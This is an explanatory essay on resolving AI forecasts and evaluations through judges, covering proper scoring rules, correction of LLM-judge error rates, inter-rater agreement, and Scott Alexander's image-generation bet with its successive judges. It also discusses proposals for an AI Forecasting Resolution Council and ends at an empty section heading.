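# Resolving AI forecasts and evaluations by a judge's verdict

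## How a forecast is settled: by a fact or by a judge's verdict

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a probability attached to a question, such as whether a model will pass a certain examination by the end of next year, or whether anyone will have built a machine that matches people in every area. Nobody can say how well the forecaster did until someone declares the answer to the question, which is called its resolution. People who evaluate AI systems have the same need on a smaller scale and many times a day, since a laboratory that wants to know how often a model answers correctly or honestly needs a way to mark each answer.

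A factual question is settled by something anyone can check, such as a published figure, a test result or a date. For a judged question, everyone agrees in advance to accept the verdict of a named judge. The judge may be a trusted researcher, a panel, a crowd of voters or a language model.

Much of what people want to know about AI is hard to settle by a fact, because nothing directly measures qualities such as "human-level intelligence". Forecasters can instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they care about, as a benchmark score does for intelligence, or they can ask a judge. However, a benchmark score can rise without any increase in intelligence, and a judge can be mistaken, inconsistent or swayed by charm.

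### What a score rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the probability she gave and the outcome declared. The obvious formula, which gives her a score equal to the probability she put on the outcome that occurred, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast is 1/6, about 17%, and over many rolls it scores an average of 0.72. A forecast of 5% averages 0.80.

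Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, bases its scores instead on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The log score is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. In the die example, an honest forecast averages −0.45 and the 5% forecast averages −0.54. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes.

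What she believes about what, though? The formula takes in the outcome declared and nothing else about the world. Write q for her probability that the judge will say yes, and r for the number she reports. Her expected log score is

q·ln r + (1 − q)·ln(1 − r).

The slope of a forecaster's expected log score, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero exactly when her reported probability r equals q, her probability that the judge will say yes. Her probability that the underlying claim is true does not enter the formula. Suppose she is 90% sure that a machine has reached human level, but thinks the panel is cautious and has only a 72.5% chance of saying so. Then she should report 72.5%, which is honest because the question was about the panel's verdict. Reporting 90% would give her an expected score of −0.71 instead of −0.59.

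Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes one drawback of having an arbiter resolve questions. Forecasters who came to think about the subject have to guess how the arbiter thinks, and some will leave. Gil adds that this drawback is small when the arbiter is trustworthy and the question's intent is clear.

### The case for facts

Vague forecasts are a reason for caution about relying on a judge's good sense. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction fails can always reply that the event nearly happened or that it will happen yet. Such arguments are never settled, so nobody learns from them. When Tetlock collected about 29,000 scoreable predictions from 284 experts, the experts were overconfident and had difficulty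 beating even simple statistical models.

The remedy was the forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran one with more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. It scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and an outcome coded as 0 or 1. The winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The team also assigned its forecasters at random to different conditions, which let it show that a short training in avoiding cognitive biases improved accuracy by about 10%. If a judge had decided the outcomes, every loser could have blamed the judge, and the pressure to admit a mistake would have faded. Tetlock and colleagues think that pressure is the chief public benefit of tournaments.

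Metaculus tells its question writers to stick to tangible facts that are "not a matter of opinion". By that standard, "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question, and one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 is better. The platform likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the terms diligently and understand them differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts will combine answers to different questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* shows how to make a vague question more precise. It changes "Will Congress do a good job?" to whether Congress's approval rating will exceed 40% on December 1, 2026, and then specifies the first update of one newspaper's approval tracker after that date.

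A question has been tightened enough if someone who can see the future could answer it without first asking what you meant. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out this clarity test in 1988, in *Decision Analysis*. Howard's clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but in his later teaching he added that she has no judgment. She can report how many ships sailed where, but not whether it amounted to aggression. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* adopt the test, and one of their examples of a question that does poorly on it comes from AI alignment: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant would want to know what counts as a goal and how to tell one from another. For such cases, the guidelines recommend replacing the vague question with a series of specific, testable propositions.

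A question settled by a judge's verdict can pass the clairvoyant test. For example, a clairvoyant could answer "Will these three people, asked on June 1, say that the system has a goal its creators did not supply?" by hearing what they will say. The test rules out vague questions that nobody in particular is assigned to decide. Naming a judge turns a vague claim into a definite event, but that event is the judge's verdict, and how much it reveals about the claim is a separate matter.

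### When the wording defeats the purpose

A forecasting question can be clear and still be about the wrong thing. David Manheim, who has written on how forecasting questions should resolve, draws a comparison with accounting. American accounting relies mainly on rules, which try to cover every eventuality beforehand. International accounting relies more on principles, a short list of things that accounts should achieve, and leaves the details to the people applying them. Rules are predictable and suit situations where one doesn't trust the accountants, but each new financial instrument opens a loophole. Forecasting platforms mostly use rules. Manheim complains that this serves forecasters, who want to know exactly what they are betting on, better than it serves readers, who want to know what will happen.

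One of his examples is a tournament question about whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea. The people who posed it wanted to know about military aggression, but for clarity they made the criterion a death in an encounter between countries. It was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Gil describes the opposite error. A market contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the Department declined to comment on intelligence matters, so the contract paid out as though there had been no launch.

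Gil calls questions like these misaligned, meaning that their literal wording departs from their intent, and distinguishes them from ambiguous questions, whose wording leaves the outcome open. Gil's remaining category is the uncompelling question, which forecasters have little interest in answering. Reducing misalignment can increase ambiguity, because looser wording lets a trusted arbiter follow the question's intent but leaves everyone else less sure how it will be resolved.

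Manheim thinks intent should decide the resolution when a question's wording is ambiguous, but should not override clear wording. Readers often disagree about whether wording is clear, so deciding which rule applies also takes judgment. Manheim grants that ambiguity works badly in a large, mixed crowd whose members neither know nor trust one another. Most public forecasting platforms have such a crowd, which seems to me too broad to share any unwritten understanding.

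Rules are the safer default on such platforms. They do not, however, do away with the person who applies them.

### Somebody still reads the criteria

In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. They had to appoint an arbiter to settle this seemingly factual question. Gil reports that as the date approached, nobody could say what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, or whether a company's test kitchen that gave the food away was selling it. The arbiter was not certain of the ruling even after making it.

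On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, and they have more discretion than the talk of objective facts suggests. If a data source closes or becomes inadequate, they look for a functional equivalent. They may declare a question Ambiguous if it remains unclear what happened, or Annulled if the events are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Nobody receives a score in either case. Metaculus also tells its moderators to assume, unless the author stresses otherwise, that a source named in a question is only a means of finding the true answer. This instruction is a principle in Manheim's sense, though it appears among rules.

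The platform appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide, for the questions it considers most important, those with a chance of being in the top 1% for impact. Even the *Freedom in the World* score, the platform's example of an objective answer, depends on the judgment of analysts at Freedom House. Factual and judged questions therefore form a range. Questions settled by a calendar date are near one end, followed by those settled by a published rating, by an administrator's reading of the terms, and by an arbiter called in after a dispute. At the far end are questions where a panel's opinion is itself the outcome.

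Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that can be settled beyond dispute tend to be small, while the ones policymakers care about, such as whether Russia is becoming more aggressive, are hard to test cleanly. One remedy is to ask a cluster of small factual questions that each bear a little on the large one. Another is a "silver standard", in which forecasters predict what a panel of experts will conclude at the end of the year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a portfolio of both sorts of question, and extend the idea to scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts when the outcome won't be known in time.

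### A model of the judge's errors

How much does a verdict reveal about the claim? Let p be the probability that the claim is true, and q, as before, the probability that the judge says yes. Two more numbers describe the judge. The true-yes rate, s, is the probability of a yes when the claim is true, and the false-yes rate, f, is the probability of a yes when the claim is false. A yes can come about by either route, so

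q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The cautious panel from the earlier example has s = 0.8 and f = 0.05. It misses one true case in five and seldom approves a false one. With p = 0.9,

q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.725.

Such a panel compresses the forecasts. Someone wholly convinced of the claim should report 80%, and someone wholly convinced of its falsehood should report 5%. A reader who takes the 80% for healthy doubt has misread certainty. To get back to the claim, one solves the equation for p:

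p = (q − f)/(s − f) = (0.725 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.9.

This also applies when the judge is a proxy rather than a person, since a proxy has a true-yes rate and a false-yes rate too. The stabbing at sea was a false yes, and the unconfirmed missile was a true case that the criterion missed.

Epidemiologists have long used this inversion, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to give the verdict or score. In its example, a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would give a model 30% if all its answers were wrong and 90% if they were all right. The raw score is accurate only for a model that is right 75% of the time. It is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger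 ones.

The correction needs values for s and f. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates them from a calibration set, a batch of items with known answers, by counting how often the judge says yes to the true items and no to the false ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately, because the variance of the result grows as 1/J², where J is s − f. An error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of 1.3 points in p for the cautious panel, whose J is 0.75, and ten points for a poor judge with a J of 0.1. Wrong values of s or f also distort the result. If the reader had assumed that s was 0.7, the same 72.5% would have implied a p of 1.04, which is impossible.

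An evaluator with thousands of marked answers can pay people to check a few hundred and estimate s and f from the results. A forecaster predicting whether a panel will announce human-level AI has no such calibration set, since the panel may rule only once, so her s and f are guesses about how the panel tends to judge. The formula is still useful, because to use it she must state her view of the AI separately from her view of the panel.

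Where the error rates are known, one can even reward forecasters for reporting p. This is the idea of *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018). Let S₁ be the score a forecast would earn if the claim were true, and S₀ the score if it were false. The forecaster receives

- [(1 − f)·S₁ − (1 − s)·S₀]/(s − f) if the judge says yes;
- [s·S₀ − f·S₁]/(s − f) if the judge says no.

Averaged over the judge's mistakes, these payments equal S₁ when the claim is true and S₀ when it is false. In the running example, reporting 90% now has an expected score of −0.33, compared with −0.42 for reporting 72.5%, so the forecaster no longer gains by predicting the panel's verdict instead of the truth. Individual payments vary widely when the judge is poor, because the s − f in the denominator is then small. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a variant that builds the noisy outcome from the forecasters'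 own predictions.

### Drift and gaming

The model also makes two complaints about judges precise. The first is judge drift, a change in the judge's standard between two verdicts, or between forecast and verdict. In the model, s or f changes while the claim stays the same. If the panel becomes harder to impress and s falls from 0.8 to 0.6, q falls from 72.5% to 54.5%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the machine. A forecaster therefore has to predict the standard the judge will hold on the day of the verdict, which is hard for a question about AI in 2035.

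Gaming the judge means tailoring what is judged to the judge's known preferences without improving what the verdict is meant to measure. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and the panel's error rates apply to each answer. The judge then approves 27.5% of them. The developer discovers that the judge prefers long, confident answers and makes all the chatbot's answers longer and more confident. If this raises f, the share of wrong answers the judge approves, from 0.05 to 0.4, approval rises to 52% even though no more answers are correct.

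Judge drift and gaming can both change the share of yes verdicts, so the share alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Having the judge mark some old items again helps. If the judge now marks them differently, it has drifted. If those marks are unchanged but new items receive better marks than a careful check can justify, gaming is the likelier explanation.

People can also manipulate the facts that settle a forecast. Gil passes on a story about a prediction market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, measured by the change in his account's total. During a livestream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and several traders made over $10,000.

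### Measuring agreement

Often nobody knows the true answers, so nobody can estimate s and f directly. One can instead give the same items to two judges and compare their verdicts. Their agreement is called inter-rater reliability, and its simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the two verdicts match.

Percentage agreement flatters judges who say yes to nearly everything, because they will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Write A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected if each judge kept the same overall rate of yes but gave verdicts independently of the other. Then

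kappa = (A − C)/(1 − C).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose two judges each say yes on 80% of items and agree on 85% of items. By chance they would both say yes on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say no on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so C, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. The judges agree on 85% of items, but that is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

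Out of 200 items, the two judges both say yes to 145, both say no to 25, and split on 30. The second judge rejects only 25 of the 40 items that the first rejects, so the pair is unreliable when rejections matter most, as they would in a search for unsafe behaviour. If each judge had said yes half the time, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.7, so kappas are hard to compare between sets with very different shares of yes verdicts.

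The same calculation measures a judge's self-consistency when applied to that judge's verdicts on the same items at two times. Neither figure measures accuracy, since two judges with the same blind spot can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Disagreement is more informative. If each item has a true answer, one of the two judges is wrong on each of those 30 split items, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%.

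## The image-generation bet and its two judges

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet one of his readers $100 on what image generators could draw three years later. They wrote down exact prompts, a pass mark and a date, and named a judge in case they disagreed. These terms were more careful than most in arguments about AI, but a second judge whom they didn't mention still became involved, and forecasters on two platforms ended up predicting that judge's opinion.

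### The terms

OpenAI had just released DALL·E 2, an image model that could capture the mood of a request but was bad at compositionality, which means arranging the parts of a scene as the words describe. When people requested a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, they mostly got the right shapes and colours in the wrong places. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought DALL·E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world. Truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to Vitor, meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

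Alexander reprinted the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. There were five prompts:

- stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat;
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox in lipstick;
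- pixel art of a farmer with a red basketball, inside a cathedral.

On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on AI, would judge. Because some models refused to draw people, the images could show robots instead.

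This rule sets a strict standard for each picture but allows most of them to fail. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in fifteen would have about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries, and so about an even chance of winning the bet. The result for such a weak model would depend on a few marginal pictures, so someone would have to decide what "every particular" requires.

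The two people who said so were Gwern and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI pays people to rate the output of AI models. The verdicts were as follows.

| Prompt | Alexander, September 2022 (Imagen) | Chen's raters, September 2022 (Imagen) | Chen's raters, January 2024 (DALL·E 3) | Alexander and Gwern, June 2025 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | no | no | no (0 of 10 images) | yes |
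| Cat in top hat | yes | yes | yes (9 of 10) | yes |
| Llama with bell | yes | split 5–5 | no (0 of 10) | yes |
| Fox in lipstick | no | no | no (0 of 10) | yes |
| Red basketball | yes | no | yes (2 of 10) | yes |
| Score | 3/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |

### An early claim of victory

Three months into the bet, Google let Alexander run the prompts through its Imagen model, with robots in place of the people. He announced the result in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Parti, another Google model, scored 2/5 and produced a third correct picture on the eleventh try, one more than the bet allowed.

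Imagen drew the farmer as a robot in a little hat. Alexander counted it as a pass because he thought requiring a robot had made the farmer harder to draw. In the same post, he failed DALL·E 2 for putting its farmer in front of the cathedral instead of inside, and admitted that he was being unkind. Both rulings are defensible, but Alexander had money at stake and needed the lenient one to win the bet.

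His readers objected, and Chen offered his staff as referees. Ten of them rated the Imagen pictures, and Surge AI reported that nine passed the best cat picture. The raters split evenly on the llama. Some of the doubters thought the supposed bell was a globe, and others weren't sure it was attached to the llama. Nobody saw a farmer in the basketball pictures, the raters did not think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the balls looked "more orange than red".

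The terms did not explain how to combine ten opinions. Under a majority rule, only the cat picture passes. If a tie is enough, the llama passes too. If the raters must be unanimous, nothing passes, because one of them thought the cat picture resembled neither an oil painting nor a factory. Alexander falls short of three passes under all of these rules, so the choice among them changes his score but not the verdict against him. Raters did differ in what they saw, though. In a separate exercise, where 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL·E 2, one counted two red basketballs in Imagen's set and said one of them was inside a cathedral.

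Chen did not dispute Alexander's view of AI. Surge AI called itself optimistic, expected models to draw all five scenes soon, and offered to raise the stakes on Alexander's side. Alexander accepted the score of 1/5 and agreed to wait. Chen had volunteered to judge the bet and was doing so in practice, while Gwern, the judge named in the terms, had not yet ruled on anything.

### One fox short

Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, repeated the exercise with two newer models and five raters. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL·E 3 passed the cat and farmer prompts, although Chen complained that even the red basketballs could have been more obviously red. It needed to pass one more prompt. The llama never had a bell near its tail and the raven never had a key, so the result depended on the fox prompt.

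Two of the fox pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but the red thing at the fox's mouth was unclear. Chen showed both to people who write detailed image descriptions for a living, without telling them the prompt. They described the first fox as floating. In the second, one saw a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth, and another saw a tongue. Chen failed both.

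Having people describe a picture without seeing its prompt is a harder test than the one in the bet, because people leave out things that are plainly there. In Surge AI's own work from 2022, people who guessed the prompt behind a cat picture mentioned neither a factory nor that the robot was looking at the cat, yet nine out of ten raters passed a picture for that prompt. With the foxes, however, the descriptions contradicted the prompt. Describers reported a floating fox where the prompt asked for a held one, and a tongue where it asked for lipstick, so Chen's ruling has better support than the method alone would give it.

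His raters had split 5–5 on the llama picture in the earlier round in 2022, but in 2024 he described it as an outright failure, with no bell on any tail. Alexander reported the verdict on the new round in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311*, writing that the models were "not quite there".

### Forecasting Chen

By then many people had predicted what Chen would say. Alexander had included the bet in his annual forecasting contest, and under the rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) he was to resolve all 50 questions himself, including the one about his own bet. That question, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, removed the conflict of interest by ending with the words "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". It was open from December 22, 2022 to December 31, 2023 and drew 85 forecasters. The displayed community forecast was 90%,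 with a central range of 86% to 91%. The question resolved No on January 14, 2024.

Alexander's 2025 account gives a different figure. He writes that users of prediction markets had put the chance of Chen granting him the win at 62%, without naming a platform. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the same number in *2023 prediction evaluations*, a review of his own bets on the contest questions. He had traded on Manifold, a play-money market, and noted that the price stood at 62% while everyone was "waiting for the judge". That places the 62% on Manifold in early January 2024, days after the Metaculus question had closed at 90%. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different groups of forecasters. When the answer came back No, a forecast of 90% scored −2.30 under the log score, and a forecast of 62% scored −0.97.

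The Metaculus community must have spent much of the year well below its final forecast of 90%. Its average score on the question was −87.9, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores zero and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A steady forecast of 90% would have scored about −232, while a steady 73% would have matched the actual score. That 73% is close to the 71% at which Mowshowitz found a buyer on Manifold in February 2023.

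The forecasters may have misjudged the models or misjudged Chen. The models were worse than the optimists hoped. DALL·E 3 failed outright on the raven and the llama, and even Alexander, who had the most reason to find a bell on the llama's tail, agreed that there was none. Mowshowitz guessed that version 6 of Midjourney would succeed, but Chen's raters then rejected every Midjourney picture they saw. Misjudging the models is enough to explain the forecasts of early 2023, since nobody could yet know what that year's models would be able to draw.

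It works less well for the 90%. By the end of the year, anyone with access to DALL·E 3 could try the prompts. Mowshowitz generated two images for each and got one clear success, one that could go either way, one that more attempts might fix, and two that looked hopeless. To expect a win from those pictures, someone had to predict that Chen would decide every doubtful case in Alexander's favor. Traders could already know that Chen was strict, because he had published his first verdict before the question opened. Mowshowitz had bet on No for this reason. He agreed that Alexander hadn't won in 2022, but noticed that Chen went further and seemed to want people to be able to work out the prompt from the picture. His advice was "Always know your judge." When the verdict came, the traders Alexander quotes were angry at Chen, not at DALL·E 3.

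So the early forecasts look like ordinary uncertainty about technology, and the late ones look more like a mistake about the judge, which in the error model means misestimating how often this judge says yes to a borderline case. The evidence is thin, since events to which a good forecaster gives a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten. General incompetence seems an unlikely explanation. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) that Metaculus placed in the 99.5th percentile across the whole contest and Manifold in the 89th, though those ranks are based on forecasts from the first weeks of 2023.

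### The judge who stopped answering

By December 2024 Alexander had probably won. That month *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google's new model 4/5, with only the raven missing. The post called Chen "a very strict grader" and said the basketball might not be red enough for him. Alexander could see no lipstick on the fox in a set of Imagen 3 pictures from the same month, so he scored the set 3/5, which would also have been enough to win.

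Alexander tried to get Chen to confirm this but could not reach him. A quick search suggested that Chen's company, Surge AI, had done so well that he was now probably a billionaire. With no one to grade the bet, Alexander let it run to its end.

Chen's silence did little harm, because the terms had always set the test for June 2025 and named someone else to judge it. A contest question about Chen's satisfaction in 2024 would have been hard to resolve, because the pictures plausibly passed but nobody else had the authority to say so. Chen had volunteered, and nobody had agreed with him how long he would serve or who would replace him. When a question depends on one person's opinion, forecasters also have to predict whether that person will be available to give it, and naming a deputy is an easy remedy.

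### Gwern and the yellow light

On June 1, 2025 a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which drew all five scenes on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won". The basketball again needed a ruling, because the picture had a yellow tint that pushed red towards orange. Gwern was willing to call the ball red because of "good old color constancy", which is why a white shirt still looks white under a yellow lamp. Chen's raters had gone by the colour they saw in the picture, while Gwern went by the colour the ball would have had in white light. Both readings of "red" are reasonable, and the bet's terms did not specify which to use.

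A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tried using a measurement instead of a judge to decide the colour of a ball in a different generated picture. The ratio of red to green in the pixels was about 1.5 for the colour of an orange, 2.5 for a fox's fur and 5 for the ball, which was similar to the red of the fox's lips. A cutoff of, say, 4 would settle such disputes in seconds, but it would also reject a red ball under yellow light, the case where Gwern thought the judge should allow for the lighting.

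The allowance did not decide the bet, because four pictures would still have passed without the ball. One reader complained that the lead lines in the stained glass often failed to join up, as they must in a real window. Rejecting that picture too would have left three, which was still enough to win. The same reader had doubts about the fox's snout, and a judge who also rejected the fox would have reversed the result. Another reader saw nothing in the cat picture that marked the place as a factory, but agreed that Alexander had won. A judge who took "in every particular" literally might have failed four of the five winning pictures.

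Chen and Gwern never scored the same pictures, so the scores of 2/5 and 5/5 don't show that Gwern was the more lenient judge. Most of the gap comes from the difference between DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. Comparing the judges' strictness would have required both of them to score the same fifty images.

### What Alexander had won

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He granted that Alexander had won under the bet's terms, but objected to concluding from five prompts that AI had mastered compositionality. He called this a motte and bailey, which means proving a modest claim and then celebrating a bold one. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company can always patch a known failure without solving the general problem. Marcus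 then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

Alexander had conceded part of this when he explained why he had taken the bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, from 2022, he imagined a version of ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, improved so that it no longer made a particular silly mistake. It would still have nothing like human intelligence, and he stressed that fixing Marcus's examples did not prove Marcus wrong. Three years later he opened his victory post by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus has a fair complaint about the word "master", since the bet's terms required far less.

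Their deeper disagreement is about understanding. Alexander holds that pattern-matching models progress from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call this real understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He points to a series of tasks that supposedly required more than pattern matching but that later models did. He also reports that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline in its paws, and a raven with a key perched on its shoulder. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admits he can't prove the comparison.

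The worry about training data is easier to check, because one can change the prompts. According to a reply under Alexander's post, the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. A sceptical reader proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. Memorised prompts are therefore a poor explanation of the win. The failures came on scenes with more parts, or stranger ones. This fits both Alexander's account of limited memory and Marcus's view that something is missing from the mechanism, so the bet could not distinguish between the two explanations.

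Another reader suggested that Gwern, or someone else, write new prompts of comparable complexity, which the model would also have to pass. That would have solved the training-data problem with little effort, but the judge would then have set the difficulty of the test as well as marking it. Marcus offered Alexander a new bet instead. He predicts that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, "evident even to a teenager". Somebody will have to decide what counts as easy when that prediction comes due in a year.

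## Forecasting what a trusted researcher will conclude

Marcus's prediction is about pictures, which anyone can look at. Questions about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, are often about things that are harder to observe. For example, whether a line of research is promising can remain a matter of opinion long after funders have had to decide. In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a company called Parallel Forecast, tried to make it possible to forecast such opinions. They set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would give verdicts to any forecasting project that asked. It was separate from Metaculus's Resolution Council.

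### Four kinds of hard question

The council's founders started from questions that give misleading results when a fact settles them. Suppose someone in 2000 had forecast that by 2020 a machine that learned only by playing against itself would play the board game Othello better than any human. By 2020 the technology very plausibly existed, since the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, should work for Othello. But nobody had bothered to build the Othello player, so on a strict reading the forecast failed, even though the forecaster had understood AI and had misjudged only which projects people would take up.

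The founders instead proposed asking whether, given the AI technology of 2020 and stated limits on resources, it would seem more than 95% certain that someone who tried could build such a player. Experts would answer this counterfactual question by judging how the attempt would have gone, without anyone having to make it.

Similarity questions arise when researchers abandon one test for another. For example, if later systems train on a new version of the video game Dota 2, someone has to judge whether their results are comparable with those of OpenAI Five, a system that played an earlier version. Without that judgment, forecasters put their effort into guessing which benchmark will be popular instead of how fast AI will progress.

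Definition questions depend on the meaning of a term. A forecast might concern a system that learns without "hard-coded domain knowledge", or from "first principles". Programmers often guide a system towards a goal by adding intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. With enough of this help, the system is no longer learning from "first principles". It is easier for a judge to decide whether a particular system has had too much help than for a question writer to define the limit for all systems in advance.

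A valuation question is a direct request for an assessment. The founders' example was about iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), an alignment proposal associated with the researcher Paul Christiano. Roughly, a person works with AI assistants to answer harder questions than the person could alone, a new AI learns to imitate the result, and the process repeats. One could ask, "How plausible will IDA seem to this evaluator in 3 years?" instead of writing a long specification of experiments that would count for or against IDA.

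Later evidence can show that a counterfactual verdict was wrong, for example if someone builds the Othello player and finds that it plays badly. A verdict that IDA seems plausible can't be checked this way, because the outcome being forecast is the evaluator's opinion. The founders therefore set two conditions for choosing evaluators for these questions. Forecasting the underlying event should generally be easier and take fewer resources than forecasting the evaluator's opinions, and people should trust that the evaluation tracks something important and natural but hard to define.

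Studying the judge must take at least as much effort as studying the research, or a sensible forecaster will study the judge instead, as Mowshowitz did with Chen. Alignment agendas seem unlikely to meet this condition, because whether IDA works may be unknown for decades, while an evaluator's past remarks about it are easy to find. A weaker form of the condition can still hold if the evaluator changes their mind mainly for reasons that a forecaster could also find by reading the research.

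### From a council to a list of questions

The plan was to start with at least five members and perhaps grow to twenty or more, all with a technical background in AI and from different organisations. They would meet about once a quarter, decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and receive a token payment. Each would publicly pledge to answer on a date fixed in advance. A project requesting a verdict had to supply the exact wording the members would see and give its forecasters the same wording.

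The founders also meant to collect the verdicts in a public dictionary to guide later cases. That would have limited judge drift, but the members did not have to give reasons, and a bare yes or no makes a poor precedent. A later panel could not tell from the Othello ruling whether the vote depended on the algorithm, the computing budget or the 95% threshold.

There is little sign that the council ever ruled on anything. Its announcement pointed to a database for verdicts and requests. When some of its founders described their next project in December 2019, they mentioned setting up the council but no verdicts from it. Four years later, other forecasters discussed a resolution council as something yet to be created.

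*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of* (2023), an essay on the limits of AI forecasting, reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin could recall at least five definitions of "human-level artificial general intelligence". A question writer can leave the term loose, so that forecasters answer different questions, or spend a great deal of effort defining it. The essay also finds most AI forecasts far removed from any decision. It suggests more useful questions, such as whether particular safety agendas will succeed and how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, will come to judge its own grants. It acknowledges that these may be worse as forecasting questions.

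Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that assigns many of its questions to a council. Several of the alignment questions specify a judge.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Can a method that inspects a model's internals systematically predict that an expensive model will misbehave? | The council, which also decides what counts as such a method |
| Do at least 85% of alignment researchers consider alignment solved? | The council's best estimate, probably following surveys |
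| Is there a proposal, over 90% likely to work, for making an AI report what it believes about the location of a diamond in a vault? | The people who wrote the document posing this problem |
| Has an AI invented at least one promising alignment idea? | The council, or a good survey of alignment researchers |
| Was a given research agenda worth a $10 million investment in 2023? | A source to be filled in |

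The judges in this table do different jobs. In the 85% question, the council only stands in for a survey that someone could run to measure what researchers believe about alignment. The vault question relies on the people who set the problem to recognise a solution. The question about a $10 million investment is a template, and most of the effort in filling it in would go into choosing the source, because a funder assessing its own grant has a reputation to protect.

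For a verdict to be worth predicting, the judge must also learn something before giving it, from events or from doing the research. One question on the list asks how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run at least ten times the scale of GPT-4's. A council could give a number, but *AI safety forecasting questions* notes that this "defeats the point a bit", because the council's members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters.

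### The Van Nostrand experiment

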